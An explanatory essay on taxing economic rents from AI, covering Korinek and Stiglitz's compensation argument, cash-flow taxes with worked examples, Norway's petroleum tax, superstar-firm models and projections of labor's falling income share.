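# Taxing the economic rents of AI: Korinek, Stiglitz and the redistribution of AI gains

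## What an economic rent is and why economists want to tax it

Artificial intelligence (AI) could make some people very rich while lowering the wages of others. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue that, under plausible conditions, a government can share those gains without slowing the progress that creates them. They describe some of the extra income from new technology as "like unearned rents", because the recipients did nothing to earn it and would have behaved the same way without it. A government could tax that income away and give it to the people who lose, without changing how anyone produces, saves or invests. Economists call such a tax non-distortionary.

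Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, supervised Anton Korinek's doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, according to the encyclopedia entry *Anton Korinek*. Korinek worked on financial crises until 2015, when he turned to the economics of AI, as Cole recounts in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). He is now on leave from the University of Virginia and leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, since it would probably have to pay a tax on AI rents. The 2017 argument predates Korinek's post by years, but he made his latest projections while at the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that taxes on "relevant companies", or a higher capital gains tax, could finance a universal basic income if AI permanently lowered the demand for labor, as Fortune (2026)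 reported.

### Rent, normal return and quasi-rent

An economic rent is income above the minimum needed to persuade someone to supply their work, asset or investment. If a singer would perform for as little as $1,000 and the hall pays $5,000, $4,000 of the fee is economic rent. The monthly rent on an apartment is mostly not economic rent, because much of it covers construction and upkeep.

Unimproved land, meaning the bare site without its buildings or drains, is the classic case. Nobody made it, and its quantity stays the same whatever its price. Economists call an input whose supply nobody can increase a fixed factor. The American writer Henry George built a political program on this fact in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He proposed that owners keep their titles and go on buying, selling and bequeathing their land, while the state taxed away what the bare site earned: "it is only necessary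 to confiscate rent." Owners would keep a small percentage of the rent, in effect as a collection fee. George would also have abolished every other tax, because he believed that land values in any civilized country could pay for the entire government.

Economists today mostly accept George's reasoning but doubt that the tax would raise as much as he expected. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend taxing the rents of fixed factors because such a tax does not distort economic decisions, but they add that it can raise only limited revenue in today's economy.

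The owner bears the whole of a tax on economic rent because the tax does not change the supply. Marshall illustrated this in *Principles of Economics* (1890) with an imagined shower of a few thousand meteoric stones, harder than diamonds. People pick them all up at once, and no more can be found. The stones can cut anything, so they earn their owners a large income. A uniform tax lowers what a stone earns by the same amount in every use, so nobody gains by moving a stone from one use to another. The number of stones also stays the same, so the owners cannot pass the tax on. Marshall then supposed that the stones were brittle and that replacements were always available at a steady cost. A tax on these stones soon falls on the people who need them, because suppliers will stop fetching new ones unless the price covers both the tax and the cost of fetching them.

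Most business assets lie somewhere between the two kinds of stone, as in Marshall's example of a tax on printing presses. At first the tax only reduces the owners' earnings. They have already paid for the presses and keep them running, so the tax looks as harmless as one on land. But when the presses wear out, printers replace them only if they expect to earn the normal return (the risk-adjusted return an investor requires before investing) after paying the tax. Fewer presses get built, and printing becomes more expensive. The old presses earned a quasi-rent, which is income that looks like rent after an investment has succeeded, but without which nobody would have made the investment.

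A data center full of AI chips is much more like the presses than the land. Taxing its earnings may stop the next one from being built, even though the existing one would remain. Korinek and Lockwood therefore class computing hardware as reproducible capital, and they warn that heavy taxes on capital that appears fixed only in the short run would reduce growth.

### A tax that falls only on rent

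A tax authority cannot see what return an investor required, so a rent tax has to leave the normal return untaxed without measuring it. A cash-flow tax does this by letting investors deduct the full cost of an investment immediately and by refunding losses. Suppose an investor who requires 10% a year can choose between two projects. Project A costs $100 and pays $110 a year later, which gives exactly the normal return. Project B costs $100 and pays $150 a year later. Since the investor would have built B for a payoff of $110, its rent is $40.

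| | No tax | 50% tax on ordinary profit | 50% cash-flow tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: investor puts in, gets back | $100, $110 | $100, $105 | $50, $55 |
| A: return | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| B: investor puts in, gets back | $100, $150 | $100, $125 | $50, $75 |
| B: return | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| State's revenue from B, in year-end value | $0 | $25 | $20 |

The ordinary profit tax takes half of A's normal return and leaves only 5%, so the investor abandons a project that was worth doing. B still goes ahead and pays $25, of which $20 is half its rent and $5 is half its normal return.

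Under the cash-flow tax, the state bears half of each outlay and takes half of each receipt. The investor puts $50 of his own money into A and gets $55 back, so A still returns 10% and goes ahead. The state also puts in $50 and gets $55 back, so it gains nothing after allowing for a 10% return on its money. From B the state receives $75. Its $50 outlay is worth $55 after a year at 10%, so it gains $20, half the rent. The tax rate could be much higher without changing either decision. At 80%, A still returns 10% and the state collects $32 from B.

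Tax scholars have long described a government in this position as an investment partner that contributes capital and shares losses as well as gains. Morrow reviews this literature in *Government as Investor*. This description holds only if companies cannot also deduct interest on their debt. Deducting the whole outlay immediately already makes up for the cost of finance, so adding an interest deduction would turn the tax into a subsidy for debt.

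Norway has run a tax of this kind on oil and gas since 2022. According to Norsk Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, companies deduct investment immediately from the base of a special tax, cannot deduct financing costs from it, and receive the tax value of a loss the following year. The special rate is 71.8%. Companies first subtract the ordinary 22% company tax from the base, so the two taxes together take 78% of an extra krone of profit (22 plus 71.8% of the remaining 78). The whole system is close to a pure cash-flow tax but not quite one, because the ordinary tax still spreads deductions over six years. It raises large sums, with estimated petroleum tax payments of about 374 billion kroner in 2025. But oil is an easy case, because the fields cannot move abroad and the state can see who is drilling.

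### Losses and luck

Korinek and Lockwood name two practical difficulties with the cash-flow tax. One is that the state must treat losses exactly as it treats gains, which governments find hard to do. A third project, C, costs $100 and has even odds of paying $220 or nothing, so it pays $110 on average. If investors require a 10% return for a gamble of this sort, C contains no rent. With full refunds, the investor puts in $50 and gets back $55 on average, so C goes ahead.

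Now suppose the investor is a new company with no other income, and the state offers no refund but lets the company deduct its $100 cost from later profits. If C succeeds, the company pays tax on $120 and keeps $160. If C fails, the deduction is worthless. The company would get back $80 on average for its $100, so it drops the project. An established firm with profits elsewhere could have used the deduction at once, so a tax without refunds also protects established firms from new competitors. Hebous and Mengistu (2024), in *Efficient Economic Rent Taxation under a Global Minimum Corporate Tax*, show more generally that a cash-flow tax leaves the normal return untaxed if losses are refunded or carried forward with interest, but otherwise distorts investment. They point out that the United States and the United Kingdom allow immediate deduction but add no interest to losses carried forward.

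The other difficulty is that a high return may be payment for risk. After C has succeeded, an official sees that $100 has become $220 and might mistake $110 of it for rent, when all of that $110 is quasi-rent. A windfall tax of 50% on everything above $110 would leave the winner with $165 and the loser with nothing, an average of $82.50, so nobody would attempt C again. A cash-flow tax with complete refunds largely avoids this problem because the state also pays half the cost of the failures, but only if the rate is flat. *The right tax at the right time* explains that if the rate rises with success, the state takes a larger share of the gains than it bears of the losses.

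The Tax Foundation (2024), an American research group, extends the objection, arguing that taxing above-normal returns can still do economic harm because they often come from risky or entrepreneurial activity. Refunds deal with much of the risk, but entrepreneurship is harder to account for. A founder who works for three years at a fraction of her market salary gives up income that never appears in the company's accounts. The state refunds none of it, yet takes its full share of the result. Even a well-designed cash-flow tax would therefore fall on some of the income that made starting the company worthwhile.

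### What is at stake when the labor share falls

Governments have had little reason to accept these complications because the labor share, the fraction of national income that pays for human work, is large in today's economies. Capital earns only about a third of output, according to Korinek and Lockwood, so economists have seen limited benefit in separating its income into rent and normal return, though AI could change that.

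*AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok 2026) reports the extreme scenario from Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which Korinek helped write. In that scenario, American output in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI, and the labor share falls from 60% to 45.2%. If output without AI is 100, workers earn 60 without AI and 59.8 out of 132.4 with it. Workers as a group are therefore barely affected, though some, especially knowledge workers, do worse. All other income rises from 40 to 72.6. These totals don't show how much of the extra 32.6 is rent and how much is the normal return on newly built machines. The amount a government could take without slowing the economy depends on that split.

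Korinek and Stiglitz aim for a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, and whether they can achieve one depends on the cost of raising the money to compensate workers. Suppose a technology brings owners $100 and costs workers $60. The owners could compensate the workers fully and still be $40 ahead. But if the tax discourages so much investment that every dollar reaching workers costs the owners two, full compensation costs $120, more than the owners gained. No transfer would then leave both groups better off, and Korinek and Stiglitz accept that workers would be rational to oppose the technology. They think this outcome is unlikely with AI but do not rule it out. A tax on true rent does not discourage investment, so the only extra cost is that of collecting it.

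Korinek and Stiglitz apply their test to broad groups because almost any invention hurts some individual, if only an entrepreneur whose rival got there first. They also reject the complaint that compensation interferes with the free market. People who did not yet know whether they would be workers or innovators would have wanted insurance against losing from an invention, and could have bought it in a perfect market. Real insurers cannot easily cover losses from something nobody has yet invented, so taxes and transfers take the place of that insurance.

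### Two sources of AI rent

AI could generate rent in two different places. The first is assets that machines cannot make more of. If machines come to do human work cheaply, these assets would limit output instead of the number of workers, and their owners would grow richer without doing anything. Korinek and Lockwood's examples include land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and datasets that nobody can replicate. They also list rare earth deposits, but caution that prospecting may find more. Henry George's reasoning applies almost unchanged to assets whose supply really is fixed.

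The other source is market power over AI itself. A company with few rivals can charge well above its costs, and Korinek and Lockwood argue that a government could tax the excess without harming production, as it could with land. But the excess is hard to identify. Unlike land, each AI model exists only because someone risked a great deal of money on it before anyone knew whether it would work, so the profits of successful models mix monopoly rent with the reward for taking that risk.

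## Windfalls to owners of what AI cannot reproduce

If machines learn to do human work cheaply, the assets they work with become more valuable. Korinek and Stiglitz's case for sharing that gain has three premises: compensation makes up for a missing insurance market, the income that workers lose goes to the owners of other assets, and taxing this unearned gain does no economic harm.

### Insurance that nobody could buy

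The missing insurance is a contract in which people agree, before they know whether an invention will help or hurt them, that the winners will pay the losers. With such contracts, every invention would leave everybody better off, so Korinek and Stiglitz think compensation makes the economy more efficient.

It is too late for workers to buy this insurance today. Suppose AI would cost a worker $20,000. A fair premium is $200 when the chance of that is 1%, but $10,000 when the chance is 50%, so a worker who buys at that point has already lost half of what she wanted to protect. She needed a policy from before anyone thought AI likely, perhaps one her grandparents signed for her. Even that might have failed, because the probability of AI may already have been above zero by the time anyone could describe it well enough to write it into a contract.

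Insurance from the winners would also be difficult to arrange, because they know more about the technology than the people they would insure, and innovators who had signed away all their gains would have little reason to work. Even an ideal contract might therefore not have shared all the gains. The insurance argument is a good reason to make up workers' losses, but it doesn't settle how to divide whatever gain remains. A skeptic can also object that nobody signed the contract, but someone who rejects hypothetical contracts can still accept the rest of the case, which concerns where the money goes and what it costs to collect.

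### A model with machine workers

Korinek and Stiglitz use the term worker-replacing progress for technology that can fully replace human labor. They write output as Y = F(K, H + M), where K is capital, H is human labor and M is machine labor. Because H and M are added, a unit of machine labor contributes exactly as much to output as a unit of human labor. Doubling all the inputs doubles output, and under competition each input earns its marginal product, the output that one more unit of it adds.

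An extra machine raises output by its marginal product, and its owner receives that whole amount. But labor is now slightly more plentiful relative to capital, so existing labor earns less and capital earns more. These two changes cancel exactly. To see why, write F_L for the wage and F_K for the return on a unit of capital. Together the two kinds of income use up all of output:

(H + M)F_L + K F_K = F

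Adding a little machine labor raises the right-hand side by F_L. It raises the left-hand side by F_L + (H + M)F_LL + K F_KL, where F_LL is the change in the wage and F_KL the change in the return on capital. Removing F_L from both sides leaves:

(H + M)F_LL + K F_KL = 0

The first term is the fall in what existing labor earns, and the second is the rise in what capital earns.

Suppose Y = K^(1/3)(H + M)^(2/3), so that human and machine labor together earn two thirds of output, and the economy starts with 100 units of capital and 100 of human labor. The first machine adds about 0.67 to output, all of which goes to its owner, while workers lose 0.22 and capital owners gain 0.22. The table shows what happens after 100 machines.

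| Income | No machines | 100 machines | 100 machines and a levy of 13.8 on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 66.7 | 52.9 | 66.7 |
| Machine owners | 0 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Capital owners | 33.3 | 52.9 | 39.2 |
| Total output | 100 | 158.7 | 158.7 |

Capital owners gain 19.6, of which 13.8 comes from workers and 5.8 from machine owners. Machine owners lose because each new machine reduces what the earlier ones earn. A levy of 13.8 on capital owners restores the workers' income and leaves capital owners 5.8 better off than before. The levy cannot discourage anyone from building the capital, because it already exists.

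Korinek and Stiglitz get the same transfer whether the other input is capital, land, entrepreneurial talent or the labor of people with different skills.

### When capital catches up, and when land runs short

In the example, the return on each unit of capital rises from 0.33 to 0.53, which gives people a reason to build more. If they can build as much as they like at the old return, they continue until there are 200 units of capital for the 200 units of labor. Output is then 200. The return falls back to 0.33, which ends the windfall, and human workers earn 66.7 again, which reverses their wage loss.

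From then on, the economy can grow by adding machines and capital alone. With 900 machines and 1,000 units of capital, output is 1,000 and workers still earn 66.7. Their share of income has fallen from two thirds to less than 7% and approaches zero as growth continues, but no worker is poorer. The transition may still be painful. Korinek and Stiglitz cite a study by Andrew Berg and colleagues in which capital takes decades to adjust to a major labor-saving technology.

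Workers fare worse if the other input is in fixed supply. Suppose K is 100 units of land and the number of machines rises to 700. Output reaches 400, but human workers earn 33.3, half of what they started with, while landowners' income quadruples to 133.3. Wages keep falling until a machine no longer earns enough to cover its cost.

Compensating workers nevertheless becomes easier. It took 70% of the landowners' gain with 100 machines, and it takes a third with 700. Workers cannot lose more than the 66.7 they began with, whereas the landowners' gain keeps growing as long as people add machines. And since nobody can build more land, the state can tax it every year without reducing the supply.

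Fixed factors can also hurt workers as consumers. Even if factories needed no land, people would still need homes, and rich owners could outbid workers for those near city centers, leaving the workers with long commutes. A fixed cash payment would then buy less and less. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider a more speculative future in which AI systems that nobody owns compete with people for land and energy. For that case, they suggest giving people resources they may not sell, or an income that rises with resource prices.

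It is uncertain which factors would stay fixed. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that AI might loosen one constraint after another, noting that people use only about 0.1% of the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun. Each loosened constraint would benefit wages but shrink the rent available to tax.

### Workers without jobs

In the model, wages fall until employers want to hire everyone, so everyone keeps a job. Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why this might not happen. First, wages may fail to adjust, because workers put in less effort when they think a pay cut is unfair, so employers avoid cutting pay. In the worst case, the market wage falls below what a person needs to live on and stay fit for work. Second, jobs may disappear faster than people can find or train for new ones. Korinek and Stiglitz offer the Great Depression as a possible example, in which better farming methods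 drove down crop prices and farmers whose land had lost its value could not borrow to move to the cities.

Unemployment makes it harder to compensate workers. When a wage falls, someone else receives the difference, but nobody receives what an idle worker would have produced. The owners' gains are therefore smaller relative to the workers' losses, and the state has less to redistribute.

### Old capital and new capital

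Korinek and Stiglitz concede that their result for capital depends on distinguishing old capital from new. In the worked example, if a tax that fails to make this distinction stops people from building the second 100 units of capital, output stays at 158.7 instead of rising to 200. Workers then receive 13.8 in compensation for a wage loss that new investment would have reversed.

A newly introduced cash-flow tax would separate old capital from new by date. Owners could deduct the cost of anything they build after the tax begins, but not of what they built earlier, so the state would take a share of everything the old capital earns. A rate of 26% would raise the necessary 13.8. But once new capital had brought the return back down, the owners of old capital would still pay 26% on their original income of 33.3, leaving them worse off than before AI. The tax on old capital would have to end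 when the windfall did for the outcome to remain a Pareto improvement.

Investors who expect the levy pose a harder problem. Korinek and Stiglitz claim only that a tax on an *unexpected* return causes no distortion, and AI is no longer unexpected. Someone who builds a power station in the hope that AI will drive up demand for electricity is taking a risk. As with the windfall tax in the earlier example, a levy that taxes gains without compensating for losses can deter the investor from building, because the apparent windfall is a quasi-rent. A government could promise to tax only what people built before a certain date, but after one surprise levy, it would struggle to convince investors that there would never be another.

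For land, the difficulty is fairness. The amount of land stays the same whatever buyers expect. But if a site sold last year at a price already inflated by hopes for AI, the seller received the windfall, and a new tax would fall on the buyer.

### Do workers as a group lose?

*A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that American workers' share of business income was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% in early 2000 and the lowest since the official series began in 1947. Labor costs per unit of output then fell at an annual rate of 0.7% in the third quarter, according to *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026), so the share fell again unless prices fell at least as fast.

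AI cannot explain most of this decline in labor's share of US income. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), the economist Gregory Daco says that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. Whether labor's share is at a record low also depends on the measure. Fortune (2026) cites figures that put employee compensation at 61.9% of the economy, down from 66.6% in 1982 but above some earlier lows.

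A falling labor share need not mean falling labor income. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, Tabarrok (2026) calculates how far the labor share could fall from 60% over ten years before workers as a group earned less than they would have without AI. He assumes that the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year. If AI raises growth to 5%, output after ten years is about 34% larger than without AI, and the labor share can fall to 45%. With 10% growth, it can fall to 28%.

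Tabarrok then considers three AI scenarios. In the pessimistic one, AI barely raises growth, the labor share falls to 56.6%, and keeping workers whole requires a transfer of 2.7% of output. In the moderately optimistic one, the labor share falls to 51.4%, but growth of 4.1% makes any transfer unnecessary. In the most dramatic one, growth is 10% and the labor share falls to 22.9%, yet the transfer is only 5.3% of output. He accepts that redistribution would be very difficult if the labor share collapsed while growth stayed ordinary.

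Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a fuller model than the 2017 one and also find that workers lose and owners collect a windfall when capital is slow to grow. Their model produced the extreme scenario described earlier, in which total labor income hardly changes although the labor share falls to about 45%. They attach no probability to that scenario. They assume that a 1% rise in what capital earns per unit increases the amount of capital by 3%. If the increase is only 1%, the average wage ends up 9.2% below its path without AI instead of 9.7% above it, and the net return to capital is 10.3% instead of 8.3%. If capital expands freely, the average wage is 30.1% higher.

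Compensation can also become nearly unaffordable. Korinek and colleagues consider a case where AI is only moderately productive, mostly replaces workers and creates no new tasks for them, and where capital is again slow to expand. Output is 7.2% higher, but restoring displaced workers' income would take 84% of that gain.

### Losses inside an unchanged total

The total holds steady in the extreme scenario, but income shifts substantially among workers. AI in this model directly affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. Wages in these occupations fall 11.5% below what they would be without AI, and 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Cognitive workers' combined earnings are 31% lower. Wages in all other occupations, such as construction, rise by 33.6%.

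Compensating cognitive workers for their loss would take about 9% of output, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost combined. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off. But Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers on this scale in response to technological change.

Tabarrok thinks this is too gloomy. He argues that much of the adjustment can happen as older accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead, though he admits this would not help much by 2030. He also points out that governments have found large sums before: American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of output in 2020, and Britain spent roughly 5% compensating slaveowners after abolition. These examples show that a state can act quickly, but the benefits were an emergency measure and the British settlement was a single payment. Compensating cognitive workers would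 take 9% of output every year for as long as their incomes stayed down.

The scenario's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of this a tax on windfalls could cover. Capital income rises by 32.6 if output without AI is 100. The capital stock is 56.3% larger, and the additional capital would account for 22.5 of the increase at the old rate of earnings. The other 10 comes from a higher rate of earnings on all capital. Only about 6.4 of that 10 goes to capital that would have existed without AI, and this amount is the closest match to the windfall in the 2017 argument. Compensating the cognitive workers would take about 12.

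The gains of workers whose skills AI cannot reproduce match much of what cognitive workers lose. By the logic of the 2017 model, electricians would receive a windfall, just as landowners do. But a government could not tax it away harmlessly, because the higher pay persuades people to leave office work and become electricians. The extreme scenario produces enough extra income to compensate everyone who loses, but most of the money would therefore have to come from taxes that affect behavior.

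That estimate leaves out monopoly profits from AI, a possible source of rent, because Korinek and colleagues assume perfect competition among the firms that sell goods and services.

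## Monopoly and superstar profits from AI

Monopoly profits in AI arise from two properties of software. Software is non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use a program without using it up. Writing the program is expensive, but another copy costs almost nothing. Software is also excludable, because its owner can use a patent, copyright or secrecy to stop others from using it. This lets the owner charge far more than the cost of a copy, which is the level competitors would push the price down to if they could copy the program.

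Korinek and Stiglitz call what innovators earn from an innovation their surplus. Part of it covers the full cost of innovating, including a normal return, and anything above that is innovator rent. They think the public would ideally pay for innovations and give them away, as it did with the research behind the internet. But they accept that private companies are often better at innovating and expect to be paid.

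### Restricted and open entry

The surplus contains rent if few others could have tried. One reason may be that only a handful of people have the necessary skills. Another is that the prospect of price competition deters rivals. Suppose a company has spent $100 million on a program, and a rival considers spending the same on an equivalent one. The rival knows that the two would undercut each other until the price fell to the cost of a copy, so it would never recover its $100 million. It therefore stays out, and the first company keeps its monopoly.

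If many equally capable people can try to innovate, they keep entering until the expected rent is zero. A few still earn fortunes, while most earn little. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that this process works smoothly, since overconfidence may attract too many entrants and the lack of insurance against failure may deter others. Innovators who know they are better than the rest can expect some rent even when anyone can enter.

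Korinek and Stiglitz count the first company's monopoly as a case of restricted entry, but entry is restricted only after a company has won the race to be first. If many companies can join that race, they may together spend as much as the monopoly is worth, which would leave no rent on average.

### A model of superstar firms

Korinek and Ng (2017), in *The Macroeconomics of Superstars*, work out how such monopolies affect wages. In their model, traditional firms in each sector compete until price equals cost. Then one firm finds a way to automate a fraction g of its tasks for a fixed cost, after which those tasks are free. If g is 0.2, the firm can make for $80 what its rivals make for $100.

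The superstar's price depends on e, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods. If e is 4, a 1% price rise reduces sales by about 4%, and a monopolist maximizes profit by charging a third more than its cost. On a cost of $80, that would be $106.67, but the traditional firms would undercut it at $100. The superstar therefore charges $100, or slightly less, and makes $20 in profit. If g is 0.5, its cost is $50 and its best price is $66.67, which the traditional firms cannot match. Profit is then 25% of the price. In general, the superstar profit share is the smaller of g and 1/e.

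The next table applies this to an economy in which every sector automates equally. It leaves out fixed costs and assumes that workers receive two thirds of whatever the superstars do not take. Output rises to 1/(1 − g) times its old level because the same workers and capital now have fewer tasks to do.

| | No automation | g = 0.2 | g = 0.25 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 125 | 133.3 | 200 |
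| Superstar profits | 0 | 25 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Workers' income | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Capital owners' income | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Labor share | 66.7% | 53.3% | 50% | 50% |

At g = 0.2, output is 25% higher and wages are flat, so the whole gain goes to profits. At g = 0.5, output has doubled, wages are 50% higher and profits are 25% of output. Once g passes 0.25, everyone's income grows at the same rate, but the labor share stays at its lower level.

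Wages do not fall in this model, unlike in the one with machine workers, because automation here saves capital and labor in equal proportion and the displaced workers find other jobs. Superstar profits are therefore a gain that workers would have shared if everybody had been free to use the technology, rather than money that workers used to earn.

The outcome depends heavily on competition and on how strongly buyers respond to price. If e is 1 or less, firms have no reason to cut the price, so they keep the entire gain as profit however far automation goes. At g = 0.5, profits would be half of output and wages would not have risen. Korinek and Ng find that two equally automated firms in each sector would set prices as if e were twice as large. The profit share at g = 0.5 would then be 12.5%, and wages would be 75% higher instead of 50%.

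A tax on superstar profits would not change the monopoly price. Korinek and Ng consider three ways to correct it. The state could subsidize the superstar's output, but that would need a lot of revenue and give more money to firms that are already very profitable. It could pay the development costs and make the technology free to all, which would also be expensive and would work only if researchers did not need the prospect of a fortune to motivate them. Or superstars could charge each customer a fixed fee and then supply the product at cost, but they would need to know how much different customers value it.

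The 2017 draft includes a section on what to do when none of these is practical, but leaves it blank. In *Labor in the Age of Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek refers to a 2018 version of the paper and proposes letting innovators have their monopoly but taxing some of the windfall.

The amount available to tax depends on the fixed costs that the table leaves out. If developing the technology cost nothing, the profits of 50 at g = 0.5 would all be rent. If it cost 40, including a normal return, only 10 would be rent. If other firms had also spent 10 on failed attempts, there might be no rent.

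### Ten companies and one winner

Suppose ten companies each spend $100 on developing an AI product. A year later, one of them earns $1,100 and the others earn nothing. Together they have turned $1,000 into $1,100, a return of 10%. If investors require 10% for this kind of risk, the industry has earned no rent, even though the winner took in eleven times what it spent. The winner's profit is a quasi-rent, because nobody would have funded the ten companies without the chance of earning it.

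If an investor puts $100 into each of ten companies, and one gains $1,000 while the other nine lose everything, the investor ends up with $1,100. If the government takes half of the gain and gives no relief for the nine losses, the investor is left with $600, a 40% loss, and no one will back the next ten companies.

A 50% cash-flow tax with refunds avoids this. Investors put in $500 and get back $550, so they still earn 10%. The state has an equal stake, so it also earns only a normal return. Suppose instead that only five companies have the skills to compete for the same $1,100. They spend $500 between them and would have invested for a payout of $550. The other $550 is rent, and the state collects half of it, $275. A well-designed tax on AI profits would therefore be harmless in both cases but raise money only where something keeps competitors out.

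Korinek and Stiglitz respond to the worry about incentives in a footnote. They see little reason to think that innovation or investment would have changed much if Bill Gates had known in advance that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. They cite no evidence for this. The claim is plausible for a founder, to whom an eleventh billion can hardly matter as much as the first. It is less plausible for investors, who need the winner's profits to make up for their other losses. In the ten-company example, a 50% tax on the winner's earnings above $600 would take $250, leaving investors with $850 after they had invested $1,000.

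AI depends heavily on such investors. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) puts investment in the trillions of dollars, so a $10 billion threshold that sounds enormous for one person could be low for a company.

*The Taxation of Superstars* (Scheuer and Werning, 2015) also gives some reason to doubt the claim about individuals. It finds that, for a given distribution of earnings, superstar effects are a reason for lower marginal tax rates. In a superstar market, being slightly better brings a much larger reward, which makes earnings more sensitive to taxes. The analysis covers taxes on earnings generally, so it does not refute a claim about returns above $10 billion, but it undermines the idea that taxing superstars is harmless simply because they earn so much.

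In Darden's *The Power of Superstar Firms Amid the Pandemic*, Korinek suggests breaking up monopolies or taxing their excess profits, but adds that such policies "can also reduce innovation."

### Patents and a tax on capital

If a government cannot transfer money directly from innovators to workers, it can shorten the monopoly that patents give innovators. When a patent expires, competitors can use the invention and prices fall. Shorter patents therefore benefit consumers sooner, but they also weaken the incentive to invent.

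Korinek and Stiglitz describe this trade-off with a formula for the present value of workers' income. Without taxes and investment, this value is the share of output that innovators do not take, divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. Suppose the discount rate is 5%, the economy grows by 2% a year and innovators take 20% of output. Workers' future income is then worth 0.8/0.03, or 26.7 times current output. If shorter patents halve the innovators' share and growth slips to 1.8%, the figure rises to 28.1. If growth falls to 1%, the figure drops to 22.5. In this example, workers gain from shorter patents as long as growth stays above about 1.6%.

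Korinek and Stiglitz show formally that a government can always lengthen patents somewhat without making workers worse off if it taxes capital and pays the proceeds to workers. The result starts from an economy without patents, where lengthening them encourages innovators to produce more worker-replacing machines and so lowers wages. It holds provided that the tax does not reduce the supply of capital too much, because a large reduction would lower wages further and leave less tax revenue to pay workers.

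Unlike a tax on pure rent, this combination slows investment, so Korinek and Stiglitz offer it only as a second-best option. It may also have limited effect in AI, because a company that keeps its model secret has no patent for the government to shorten. They also note that network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, can preserve a monopoly after its patent expires. In that case, they again suggest taxing monopoly profits.

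### Whether monopoly profits could cover workers' losses

Jackson and Kanik's model has three kinds of workers. Some, such as routine coders, compete with AI, others, such as machine learning engineers, build it, and the rest, such as nurses, do neither. The wages of workers who compete with AI follow its price, because no employer will pay a person more than the equivalent AI costs.

A company with a monopoly on AI charges more and sells less than companies in a competitive market would. The wages of workers who compete with AI therefore fall more slowly, but output is lower and there is less to redistribute. When AI first becomes good enough to use, a tax on the monopolist's profits cannot fully compensate those workers, because the monopolist has a thin margin and few sales, while the price of AI already affects the pay of everyone who competes with it. To make up the shortfall, the government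 also has to tax the people who build AI, whose wages are rising. As AI improves, the monopolist's profits exceed the workers' losses, and a profit tax alone is enough to compensate them.

The timing matters because losses could come years before the rent meant to pay for them. Jackson and Kanik's extra tax on AI builders is harmless in their model only because they assume people work the same amount whatever the tax.

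### Who earns AI rents today

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, see two threats to competition in AI. The market may tip toward one company that gets far enough ahead, and AI developers may merge with their suppliers or with businesses that use their models. Training an advanced model requires so much computing power and data that the market could become extremely concentrated, according to Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft. Korinek and Vipra were warning about the future, however, and in an article for INET, an economic research institute, they described competition among the developers at the time as fierce.

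If that competition lasts, there may be little for a government to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that owners of AI models collect 25% of the value that AI adds as pure rent, a figure chosen for illustration. Without that assumption, competition in the simulation eliminates the net return and leaves no permanent surplus to tax.

Company accounts do not reliably show whether a company earns economic rent. An AI laboratory can make a large profit on its current model and still report a loss because it spends even more on the next one. If it has to keep spending just to keep its customers, the profit on the current model is not rent. A chip designer's high profits may reflect a lack of rivals, or they may repay years of research that could have failed.

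The rent may also go to a company other than the one that sells AI to the public. Suppose a laboratory would earn $100 million after paying all its costs except chips, but only one supplier makes the chips it needs. The supplier can raise its price until it receives most of the $100 million, leaving very little for a tax on the laboratory to collect. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, therefore looks for market power in the structure of the whole chain. It cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is an unreliable measure of market power, since a company can also win customers by being more efficient.

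Scarce employees could also capture the rent. In *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks*, Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques (2021) ask why neither ordinary workers nor ordinary capital seemed to gain much from digital technology. By their measure, capital's share of income in American non-financial companies fell from 29.5% in 1984 to 17.1% in 2012. They propose that the gains went to a third input that technology cannot duplicate, mainly exceptional people. About 3% of American workers belong to what they call the superstar economy, and this group's share of national income almost doubled between 1980 and 2016.

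A cash-flow tax on companies would miss rent paid out as salaries, because companies deduct salaries. If laboratories bid against each other for the same few researchers, monopoly profit can go into the researchers' pay before any of it is taxed as profit. The government could tax the researchers' income instead, but it would have difficulty separating the rent in a salary from the pay needed to get someone to do the job.

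Benzell and colleagues also include in the third input what they call virtual real estate, such as a social network that everybody has joined. Many networks might have served equally well at the start, but everyone could gather on only one, and its owner now collects something close to land rent.

### What rising markups show

Estimates for the wider economy suggest that monopoly profits were growing well before modern AI. Korinek and Ng cite Jan De Loecker and Jan Eeckhout, who found that the average American company's markup over marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, rose from 18% in 1980 to 67% in 2014. A later version of their work estimated a rise from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Korinek and Ng also cite Simcha Barkai's estimate that labor's and capital's shares of American income each fell by about 7 percentage points between 1984 and 2014, while the share going to profits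 rose by 14. They interpret most of that increase as superstar profits.

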